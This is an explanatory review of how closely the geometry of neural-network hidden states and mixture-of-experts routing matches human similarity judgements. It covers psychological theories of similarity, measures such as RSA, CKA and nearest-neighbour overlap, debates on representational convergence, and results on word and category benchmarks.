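# How far the geometry of hidden states and expert routers in neural networks matches human judgements of similarity

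## What does it mean for a network to share our sense of similarity?

A neural network turns each input, such as a word or a photograph, into a list of numbers called a vector. Each vector marks a point in a space of many dimensions, so one can measure the distance between two inputs and check whether the inputs that lie close together are the ones people call similar. Researchers in cognitive science and machine learning call the degree of match representational alignment. Many recent language models also contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small component called a router uses the vector to send the input to a few of many parallel sub-networks, the experts. If the vectors follow human similarity judgements, the choice of experts might too, and a person might then be able to predict from an input's meaning which parts of the model will process it.

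All of this presupposes that human similarity is definite enough to be matched. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about that for half a century.

### How people judge similarity, and how researchers ask them

Similarity differs from relatedness. A dog and a wolf are similar because they are alike in shape, ancestry and behaviour. A dog and a leash are related because they appear in the same scenes and sentences, though they have almost no properties in common. The difference matters especially for language models because they learn from which words occur together, and "leash" occurs with "dog" just as often as "wolf" does. A vector space that put "dog" beside "leash" could therefore capture how words are used in text but represent similarity poorly.

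The oldest way of collecting judgements is the rating scale. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Amos Tversky had Israeli students rate pairs of countries on a 20-point scale. Ratings are easy to understand, but large sets require a great many of them, since 1,854 objects already make 1.7 million pairs. In arrangement tasks, people instead place items on a surface, putting more dissimilar items farther apart. Tversky describes an early version by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who fixed one item at the origin of a semicircular board and asked participants to place a second item at the distance that felt right.

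In the third common method, the odd-one-out task, people see three items and pick the one least like the other two. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes how Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 online participants, for the 1,854 everyday objects in the THINGS database. Those choices cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets. Hebart's group therefore fitted a vector to each object so that objects people judged similar were close together, and many later comparisons use these vectors instead of the raw choices. In a variant, the anchored triplet, people see a reference item and say which of two others is more like it.

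Researchers can also measure similarity indirectly. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) lists several ways: people confuse similar things more easily, take longer to call them different, and more often "recognise" a new item when it resembles old ones.

None of these tasks fully specifies what the participant should attend to. Given dog, wolf and leash, a participant can follow the instruction by removing the leash because the two animals are alike, or by removing the wolf because the dog and the leash belong together.

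### Distance, features and respects

The psychologist Roger Shepard gave the geometric view of similarity its best-known form in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987). Someone who has learned a response to one stimulus, such as a tone, will also give it to other tones, with a probability that falls as the tones become less like the original. Shepard looked for distances between stimuli that would let a single falling curve relate distance to the probability of generalisation for every pair, and he called the result a psychological space. The curve was close to exponential decay, with the probability roughly proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance in suitable units. Each equal increase in distance therefore cuts the probability by about the same factor.

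Shepard also derived the curve from first principles, and Shepard and Kannappan restate the argument in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Suppose that a forager eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill. The berry belongs to some natural kind, which occupies a region of the psychological space, but the forager does not know where the region lies or how large it is. The chance that a second berry is harmful is the chance that a region containing the first berry also contains the second. Averaged over all candidate regions, this chance falls as the distance between the berries grows. It falls approximately exponentially for any reasonable assumption about the sizes of regions, and exactly exponentially under the assumption that builds in the least prior information. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, point out that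 the original derivation covered only generalisation from one known item to one new item, and only for stimuli that can be points in a continuous space.

Ten years before Shepard published his law, Tversky argued against treating similarity as a distance. A distance must satisfy three conditions: nothing is closer to a thing than the thing itself, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and the distance from a to c is never more than the distance from a to b plus that from b to c. Tversky thought the first condition somewhat problematic, the second false and the third "hardly compelling". He adapted an example from William James to challenge the third: Jamaica is similar to Cuba in geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics in 1977, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He granted that such examples do not strictly refute the condition.

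Tversky found evidence in experiments that similarity judgements are not symmetric. Of 69 participants, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two other groups rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with each group given the opposite order for each pair. On average, participants rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the reverse. Letters flashed on a screen showed a similar asymmetry. Participants judged a letter identical to a standard in 17.1% of trials when the standard contained all of the letter's strokes, and in 12.4% when the letter contained all of the standard's strokes.

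Tversky's alternative treats each object as a set of features. Write A and B for the features of objects a and b. The similarity of a to b is then

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where f measures how salient a set of features is, A ∩ B holds the features that both objects have, and A − B holds those that a has and b lacks. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive ones lower it. If people weigh the features of the first-named object more heavily (α greater than β), asymmetry follows. In a test with 12 vehicles, one group of people listed features and another rated similarity. Simple counts of shared and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at 0.72, and measures that took account of how many people had named each feature reached 0.87.

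The weight people give to each feature depends on context. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% did, apparently because people now grouped Sweden with Norway and Austria with Hungary. That drop of 35 percentage points was much larger than the average shift of 9 points across all 20 such sets.

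People can judge pairs differently when asked about difference instead of similarity. In one group, 67% judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while in another group 70% judged the two Germanies more *different* from each other than Ceylon and Nepal. People knew more about the Germanies, so that pair had more shared features and more distinctive ones. This is a reason to be somewhat careful with odd-one-out data, since that task asks for the most different item and the anchored version asks for the most similar. In practice the gap may be small. In Tversky's data, ratings of similarity and difference for 21 pairs of countries had a correlation of −0.98, and Studdiford and colleagues find that the two triplet tasks yield comparable structures. Tversky also allowed that symmetry is often a useful approximation.

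The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more radical objection. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of an essay of 1972, he argued that "a is similar to b" has no content until someone names the respect in which they are similar. In the original English, which Medin and colleagues quote, "is similar to" works as "little more than a blank to be filled". Counting shared properties does not fill the blank. If a property is simply a class of things, then in a universe of n things any two of them belong together to exactly 2^(n−2) classes, so every pair shares the same number of properties. We have to count only the *important* properties, and which ones are important depends on who is asking and why. At an airport, a bystander compares suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the owner by destination. Two glasses of clear liquid look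 more alike than either does to a glass of red liquid, but a thirsty person will group them differently after learning that one of the clear ones holds hydrochloric acid and the red one holds dyed water.

Goodman also concluded that laboratory experiments on sensory qualities create a measure of similarity more than they discover one, though he granted that they produce orderly maps of those qualities. His conclusion bears directly on the datasets researchers now use to test networks.

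Medin and colleagues took the charge seriously but did not think it fatal. People agree fairly well when they rate similarity, and maps built from their ratings predict how they sort things into categories. The respects in which people compare things change with context, but they do so systematically. For instance, people rate a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when the context is pets. A sceptic can reply that people agree partly because experimenters and participants share tacit assumptions about which features count. This reply has some force, and it would apply equally to a network trained on text written by people with those assumptions.

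Robert Nosofsky had already shown in 1986 how a geometric theory could accommodate context. His proposal keeps one underlying space and lets attention stretch or shrink its axes. In its usual form the distance between x and y is

d(x, y) = (Σₘ wₘ |xₘ − yₘ|^r)^(1/r)

where xₘ is the position of x on dimension m, wₘ is the attention that the current task gives to that dimension, and r is 2 for ordinary straight-line distance or 1 for "city-block" distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. Similarity then decays exponentially with d, as in Shepard's law. Nosofsky, in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, recovered a space for 16 simple stimuli from the errors people made in telling them apart, and used it to predict how people would sort the same stimuli in four different categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate,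 and the assumption that attention changes the similarities from task to task was key to the fit.

With simple stimuli, the experimenter knows the axes in advance. Nobody knows them for photographs or words, but directions in a model's vector space can still be reweighted to suit the context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, trained a small add-on to image models that uses a context image to do this. One example uses a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the fixed geometry makes the dog the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When the context image was a deer, both people and the context-sensitive model picked the canoe. Across their tests, the reweighting improved the prediction of human choices by up to 15% over a version without context.

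There is therefore no single human metric for a network to match. A finding that a model "agrees with human similarity" applies to particular items, with a particular instruction and context, and to an average over particular people. Disagreement among those people also limits how well any model could score (the noise ceiling). Within such a setting, human judgements can be stable enough to measure, which is all that most of the research needs. Problems arise when someone applies a result from one setting to another, for example from odd-one-out choices about pictured objects to the meanings of words in running text.

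### Vectors inside a network

Shepard and Kannappan compared the step from physical stimulus to psychological space with the step from a network's inputs to its hidden units, the units between input and output. In their small simulation, a response learned for one of 20 stimuli spread to its neighbours through the hidden units that both stimuli activated, and it faded exponentially with distance. They then let the network adjust its hidden connections while it learned ten classifications in succession, all with the same boundary. Afterwards, new learning generalised less across that boundary. Training had stretched the space where a distinction mattered for the task, and there is no reason to expect less stretching in large models, whose tasks differ from ours.

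A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a starting vector, which a stack of layers then updates. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, written h here, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. The layers also pass information between tokens, so the hidden state for "bank" after "river" differs from the one after "savings". The word "dog" therefore has no single hidden state, whereas an image model can give each picture a fixed vector. Anyone who compares a language model with human judgements has to choose a layer, a surrounding text and a token position, and different choices can give different answers.

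They also have to choose a measure of closeness. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, ‖x − y‖. Cosine similarity depends only on direction:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine and Euclidean distance can rank neighbours differently. For example, the vector (1, 0) is closer to (3, 0) than to (1, 1) by cosine (1 against 0.71), but closer to (1, 1) by Euclidean distance (1 unit against 2).

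Both measures are symmetric, so neither can reproduce Tversky's finding about North Korea and China from one fixed pair of vectors. They also have nothing like Nosofsky's attention weights, so every entry of the vector counts in the same way, whether or not it is relevant to the comparison a person has in mind.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

In an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer includes a feed-forward network that processes each token's hidden state separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with N networks of the same size or smaller, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, explains that this is appealing because the total number of parameters can grow with N, while the computation for each token grows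 roughly with the number of experts in use.

The layer works in three steps. First the router scores the experts:

g = P h

P is a matrix with one row for each expert, and the score of expert i, its router logit gᵢ, is the dot product of row i with the hidden state. In top-k routing the layer then keeps the k experts with the highest logits. Call this set K. Finally it turns the logits of the chosen experts into weights that sum to 1 and adds the weighted outputs to the hidden state:

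wᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ), with the sum over the experts in K

y = h + Σᵢ wᵢ Eᵢ(h), again over the experts in K

where Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i. Suppose there are four experts with logits 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts process the token, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do nothing. Some designs add shared experts that process every token regardless of the scores.

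Models differ considerably in how many experts they have and use. Li cites Mixtral, which has 8 experts in a layer and uses 2 for each token, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 128 and uses 8. That allows 28 possible pairs of experts in a Mixtral layer and about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight in a Qwen3 layer. Training must also keep the experts about evenly used, usually by adding a penalty called a load-balancing loss. Otherwise, some experts receive more tokens than they can process, while rarely used ones hardly learn.

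### Answers, hidden states and routes

Discussions of whether a model shares our sense of similarity often conflate three questions. One is whether the model answers as people do. Studdiford and colleagues tested this by giving about 35,000 anchored triplets to each of 77 open-weight models. They chose to compare answers rather than hidden states partly because no general method exists for finding which parts of a model carry human-like semantic knowledge across different model families, and partly because giving people and models the same test is fairer.

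Researchers test whether hidden states are *arranged* as people would arrange the items by comparing tables of pairwise similarities, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). A network that gives good answers may still match people poorly on this test, because its later layers can give great weight to a few directions in the hidden state and almost none to the rest, much as attention does in Nosofsky's theory. A plain cosine is computed over the whole vector, including the directions that later layers barely use.

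The routing may not follow that arrangement. The hidden state affects the choice of experts only through the product P h, and training adjusts P to help predict text and spread the load across experts, with no term that rewards agreement with human categories. A model could therefore pick the leash as the odd one out, give "dog" and "wolf" similar hidden states at that layer, and still send the two words to different experts.

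## How is the match measured, and when do the measures mislead?

Human ratings and hidden states have no common scale, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the relations between items rather than the items themselves. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Ramidi and Scharp describe the usual procedure, which is to compute the similarity of every pair of items within each space, often as a cosine, and then correlate the two tables of similarities, for example with Spearman's rank correlation.

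### RSA by hand

The words dog, wolf, leash and car form six pairs. The table gives invented values for each pair: ratings from people who judged similarity, ratings from people who judged relatedness, and cosines from a language model. Each value's rank within its column is in brackets.

| Pair | Similarity (0–10) | Relatedness (0–10) | Model cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 9 (1) | 7 (2) | 0.61 (2) |
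| dog–leash | 2 (3) | 9 (1) | 0.68 (1) |
| dog–car | 1.5 (4) | 4 (3) | 0.40 (3) |
| wolf–leash | 1 (5) | 2 (5) | 0.33 (4) |
| wolf–car | 0.5 (6) | 1 (6) | 0.21 (6) |
| leash–car | 3 (2) | 3 (4) | 0.29 (5) |

Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. When there are no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / (m(m² − 1))

where D is the difference between a pair's two ranks and m is the number of pairs, here 6. Between the similarity ratings and the cosines, the differences are 1, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 3. Their squares add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210, or about 0.54. Between the relatedness ratings and the cosines, the squares add up to only 2, and ρ is about 0.94. The model is the same in both cases. Only the instruction to the raters has changed, and it has turned a middling score into a nearly perfect one.

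Four words are also far too few to rule out a chance match. If the model's vectors for "wolf" and "car" were swapped, so that dog–car had a cosine of 0.61 and dog–wolf only 0.40, the correlation with the similarity ratings would still be 0.54. Two of the 24 ways to assign the four vectors to the four words reach this score, so a random assignment would do as well one time in twelve. Chance matches are rarer in larger sets of items, but they decline less quickly than the number of pairs suggests, because every item appears in many pairs and one badly placed vector affects all of them.

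### Other measures of the match

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of pairwise similarities too, but it uses the size of the entries and not just their ranks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Put one model's vectors for n items in the rows of a matrix X and the other model's vectors in the rows of Y, and subtract the mean from each column. Linear CKA is then

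CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine between the two tables of dot products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, if one reads each table as a single long vector. It runs from 0 to 1. To compare a model with people, researchers can fill Y with vectors that they have fitted to human choices.

Rotating or reflecting either space, or multiplying all its vectors by the same positive number, doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map gives every pair of models the same score once the models' vectors have at least as many entries as there are items, provided each model's vectors are linearly independent. Hidden states often have thousands of entries, while human datasets may cover only a few hundred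 or a couple of thousand items.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is a weaker test. For each item, the researcher lists the k nearest neighbours in each space, finds the share that appears in both lists, and averages over items. With k = 1 and the invented numbers above, raters who judge similarity pair "dog" with "wolf" and "leash" with "car". In the model, the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "leash", and that of the other three words is "dog". The lists agree only for "wolf", so the overlap is 0.25. This is below the overlap expected by chance, which for n items is k/(n − 1), or one third here. If the raters judge relatedness instead, all four neighbours match and the overlap is 1.

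These measures can disagree about the same two spaces even when none of them is faulty. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, order them by strength. If two spaces have identical distances, they also rank all pairs identically, and identical rankings give every item the same neighbours in both. The converse does not hold. For example, squaring every distance in one space preserves all ranks and neighbours but can lower CKA.

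Odd-one-out accuracy measures how often a model's vectors match individual human choices. In each triplet, the researcher finds the pair with the most similar vectors and takes the remaining item as the model's answer. For dog, wolf and leash, the invented cosines make dog and leash the closest pair, so the model's answer is wolf. Random guessing is right a third of the time.

Because people disagree with each other on this task, its noise ceiling is well below 100%. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, estimate it from an experiment in which 30 participants judged the same 1,000 triplets of THINGS images. On average, one participant's answer matched the majority vote of the other 29 in 67.8% of cases. The useful range therefore runs from 33.3% (chance) to 67.8%, and a model that scores 55% has covered about 63% of it.

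A low correlation can reflect noisy human data as much as a poor model. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, compared models with human ratings of 360 photographs of rocks, which form 64,620 pairs. Most pairs had only one or two ratings, and correlations for individual pairs were modest for every model. When the researchers averaged the ratings over the 30 types of rock, most of the correlations became strong. They also warn that one correlation over a whole table of similarities can hide agreement. A model and a person may both arrange rocks by lightness and grain size but weight them differently, and their tables will correlate poorly even though the dimensions match.

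### What a probe shows

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a word names an animal, from hidden states. If it succeeds on words it was not trained on, the hidden states contain that information, but the distances between those states may not reflect it.

A toy example with two-entry vectors shows why. Let dog be (10, 1), wolf (−10, 1), leash (10, −1) and car (−10, −1). The sign of the second entry separates the animals from the artefacts, and a linear probe would find it easily. Yet dog is 2 units from leash and 20 from wolf, and its cosine similarity is 0.98 with leash and −0.98 with wolf. The first entry, whatever it stands for, determines almost all of the geometry because it is so much larger than the second.

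Kornblith and colleagues make this point more generally. Multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix A, and the weights that read it by the inverse of A, leaves the network's output unchanged. A linear probe can compensate in the same way, but the distances between hidden states may be very different. Kornblith and colleagues still think distances are meaningful, because gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of each direction, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of greatest variation and so with similar distances. A poor RSA score therefore describes how a trained network arranges its inputs, but it is weak evidence that the network lacks the information people use.

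### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers can also train a probe on the similarity judgements themselves. They learn a single matrix W that multiplies each of a model's vectors, so that dot products between the new vectors predict people's odd-one-out choices. This improves predictions a great deal. Avitan and Golan designed a simulation to test whether the model with the best predictions after fitting has the most human-like representation.

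For each of 20 vision models, the researchers fitted a full matrix W to 4.5 million human judgements of the THINGS images. They then adjusted the randomness of each fitted model's choices to match the human noise ceiling. Each model in turn generated artificial answers in place of the human participants. The researchers fitted all 20 models, including the one that generated the answers, from scratch to part of this artificial data and tested them on triplets of images left out of the fitting. If the method is sound, the model that generated the data should predict it best. They ran 600 simulations at each of 18 training-set sizes.

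With a few thousand training triplets, the model that had produced the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, where chance would be 5%. At 100,000 triplets, a typical size for a small experiment, it ranked first less than half the time, and even at 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. Limiting every model to 500 features, which gave them all the same number of adjustable weights, did not help. The errors were also systematic. In particular, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, often ranked first when another model had produced the data.

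Avitan and Golan traced much of the difficulty in recovering models to the fitting. Models whose geometry had to change most to match people were harder to recover, and so were models whose fitted vectors varied along many dimensions. Less flexible fitting made the models easier to tell apart but less accurate on the real human data. With the full matrix, several models came close to the noise ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others.

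The exact percentages depend on which 20 models are compared, and the study covers only this one task. Real experiments are harder in one respect, because the human mind that produced the answers is not among the candidates. High accuracy after fitting is still good evidence that a model's vectors contain the information needed to predict human choices, but it is poor evidence that the model arranged its vectors in a human way before the fitting, or that it did so better than another model with a slightly lower score.

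### How much convergence survives calibration?

Measures that involve no fitting can also mislead, and the most thorough argument about them concerns agreement between models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason it gave is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a more general model has fewer possible representations. To test the idea, the researchers gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how much the nearest neighbours of each photograph overlapped with those of its caption. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text.

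Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that model size distorts such comparisons. When vectors have many entries and there are few items, even unrelated vectors get a CKA score well above zero, and this chance level grows roughly with the ratio of entries to items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which rises by chance as the number of layer pairs grows. Larger models tend to have more entries per vector and more layers, so their scores would rise even if their representations had nothing in common.

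Their remedy is to shuffle the items of one model, so that each photograph gets a random caption, and to compute the score again. Repeating this, say 200 times, shows what scores arise by chance. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, and the highest possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 thus becomes 0.20. If the researcher reports the maximum over layers, each shuffle must also take the maximum over layers.

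Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 photographs and captions. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because that measure's chance level depends on k and the number of items, and hardly at all on the model's width. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

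Even the agreement about neighbours may be rather coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the set, and in a set that small an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of neighbours at 10 and enlarged the set to 15 million images and captions. The overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. The agreement between vision and language models held steady when the number of neighbours grew with the set to cover the nearest 1%. The paper also found that recent language models no longer align better with vision models as their reasoning benchmark scores rise.

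Shi and colleagues dispute part of both critiques. In a larger set, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to each item, so a fixed k tests agreement at a finer scale. They attribute at least part of the collapse to this change. They also show that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a trend, because the chance level of the maximum differs between models. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the language model, its trend with model size kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

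*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers the minimum spanning tree as another candidate for what models share at a global scale. This tree is the set of links that joins all the items with the least total distance. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour. Comparing these trees therefore adds little to neighbour overlap with k = 1.

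The finding that vision and language models agree on broad categories has held up, but there is much weaker evidence that they are converging on a single detailed geometry.

Large dot products dominate CKA's formula, and calibration against shuffled items does not remove this weakness. If one item in a hundred lies extremely far from the rest in both models, CKA approaches 1 however differently the two models arrange the other 99. Avitan and Golan list *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, by Davari and colleagues (2023), among a dozen works that question whether common alignment measures identify the underlying structure. When Koepke and colleagues compared photographs and captions, three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA restricted to those three directions gave a correlation of 0.75, which fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

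### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

The experiments of Huh and colleagues compare models with models. Their evidence about people consists of a short survey of earlier work on brains and visual similarity. It would be a mistake to fill the gap by reasoning that if models agree with one another, and one of them agrees with people, then all of them do. Correlation does not carry over in this way. If model A has a correlation of 0.7 with model B and of 0.7 with human ratings, the correlation between B and the ratings can be as low as

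0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = −0.02

which is no agreement at all.

Models can also agree closely within a group but less closely across groups. Koepke and colleagues found RSA correlations of about 0.82 between vision models from different families, and of 0.94 to 0.98 between language models when comparing the order of items within a category. Over the whole set, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that among vision models. A person's judgements could not closely match both groups.

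Ramidi and Scharp accept that independently trained models share a good deal of structure, but they doubt that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. The structure might come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from the human environments that supply all the data. Agreement between models would be indirect evidence of agreement with people if the structure comes from people, but not if it comes from the algorithms. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related criticism that, without a better account of what gives a representation its content, the Platonic hypothesis may rest on spurious correlations mistaken for real representation. Determining which explanation applies to a given set of items requires human data.

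Some researchers now compare models concept by concept, which makes it easier to involve people. They use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a hidden state as a few active features, or latents, from a large learned dictionary. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that such comparisons often treat as one. Translation means that the dictionaries can be used to convert one model's hidden state into the other's. Concept consistency means that matching latents become active for the same input in both models. In the paper's experiments, training for either property did not reliably produce the other.

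They then checked their alignment score against human judgement. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a latent in one model, and chose which of two other sets of images came from the matching latent in the other model. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for latents with high alignment scores as for those with low scores, and 2.75 times as high as in a control without training for alignment. So the score tracks something that people can recognise. But because the models had already grouped the images, the task does not test whether people would have grouped them in the same way.

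### Controls for a sound comparison

A comparison between a model and people needs a null baseline, made by shuffling the items and repeating every step of the real analysis, including any search for the best layer. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees require restricted shuffles when items come in groups. If a researcher shuffles animals and vehicles together, a model can beat the baseline merely by separating the two categories. Shuffling the animals only among themselves tests whether the model also orders them as people do. The comparison also needs enough items. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA became stable at 10,000 images, and a version that emphasises small distances needed 30,000, both far more than the number of objects in THINGS.

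The noise ceiling should come from repeated judgements of the same items under the same instruction. A ceiling from one task is a poor guide to the ceiling for another, and one or two ratings per pair are hardly enough to estimate one.

If the comparison involves fitting, the test must hold out whole items and not just triplets, because the same photograph can appear in both a training triplet and a test triplet. Avitan and Golan held out whole images, and the wrong model still often scored highest. They therefore recommend running simulations to check whether an analysis can recover a known model, and choosing test items for which the candidate models make different predictions.

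Finally, the researcher has to state in what respect people judged the items similar, and include items that can separate it from the alternatives. A list of pairs like dog–wolf and wolf–car cannot distinguish similarity from relatedness, because the first pair is high on both and the second is low on both. Pairs like dog–leash can, because they are related but not similar.

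## Do hidden states order words and objects as people do?

### Words and sentences

Ratings of word pairs are the simplest human data to compare with a language model's vectors. SimLex-999 has 999 pairs of English words, and raters were told to judge similarity and disregard association, so "clothes" and "closet" get a low score. The same pair scores high in WordSim-353, an older set of 353 pairs in which association counts. A model that has learned only which words occur together can do well on WordSim-353 but should do badly on SimLex-999. In sentence-similarity benchmarks, people rate how close two sentences are in meaning, usually from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). These benchmarks are weaker evidence about individual hidden states, because the researcher must merge the vectors of many tokens into one, and the method of merging affects the score.

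SimLex-999 is the most direct test of similarity in the strict sense, and older word vectors do poorly on it. FastText, which learns one fixed vector for each word from the text around it, has a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.78 for the hidden states of LLaMA3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model.

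Each prompt listed some descriptions, each followed by the word it defines, and ended with a description whose word the model had to supply. Given "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the model should answer "moon". The researchers used the hidden state that produced this prediction as the model's vector for the concept. They chose a version of LLaMA3-70B trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

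The model named the right word for 79.5% of the THINGS objects in the test set when the prompt had one example, and for 89.5% when it had 24. Adding examples also changed the arrangement of the hidden states. The researchers compared the table of pairwise similarities from each prompt with the table from a 120-example prompt. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. Agreement with SimLex-999 also rose as they added examples, and the figure of 0.78 comes from prompts with 72. The same model can therefore match human judgements more or less closely depending on the text before the item.

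Part of the language model's advantage over FastText may come from the descriptions, because the language model received a definition and FastText only a word. Definitions often name the category. The definition of "guitar" that Studdiford and colleagues list for the THINGS objects begins "a stringed instrument", and if a model receives this phrase for both guitars and banjos, its input already contains much of what makes them similar. A definition also removes ambiguity, since a "bat" may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but this probably explains little of the gap. Xu and colleagues also tested sense vectors, which give each dictionary sense of a word its own vector, and these reached only 0.51.

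### Broad categories and typical members

A model could score well on word pairs by separating birds from furniture, even if it could not tell a typical bird from an unusual one. People find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, a difference psychologists call typicality. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested how well models capture both categories and typicality. They digitised ratings of both from three classic 1970s studies, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which gave them 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these ratings with the vectors of more than 40 language models, rather than with the models' answers to questions.

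To compare categories, they used k-means to sort each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. K-means looks for clusters whose members lie close to their average. They scored the overlap between clusters and categories with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' starting vectors, before any layer has processed the word, and about 0.55 for the best layer of each model. Every model did better than chance.

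Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an early Google model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matches or exceeds the scores of models a hundred times larger. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas most current language models learn to predict the next word from the text before it. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, scored about as well as recent models at their best layers. A model can apparently learn these categories from fairly simple facts about which words occur in which contexts.

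Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of its training. Its agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. Meanwhile, the layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd, which a comparison using only the last layer would not have shown.

The typicality results were much weaker. The researchers measured the cosine between each item's vector and the vector of its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these cosines with the human ratings. For starting vectors, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word. The correlations were even weaker in the layers that separated categories best.

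These low figures need careful interpretation because a starting vector for "robin" has not yet passed through the layers that combine and refine information, so it is a poor guide to what a large model computes about robins. The cosine with the category name is also only one measure of typicality. Rosch's theory holds that categories are organised around their most typical members, which suggests measuring distance from the centre of the category instead, and the word "bird" need not lie there. But the correlations are weaker in the later layers, which counts against the idea that more processing would raise them.

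Xu and colleagues found much more agreement within categories when they asked about one property at a time. They used LLaMA3-70B's hidden states to predict people's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as the speed or size of animals. The correlation with the human ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of them, with a median of 0.82. Predictions were worst for ratings of clothing by age. The researchers also used hidden states to sort THINGS objects into broad categories. They assigned each object to the category with the most similar average vector and were right 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for FastText.

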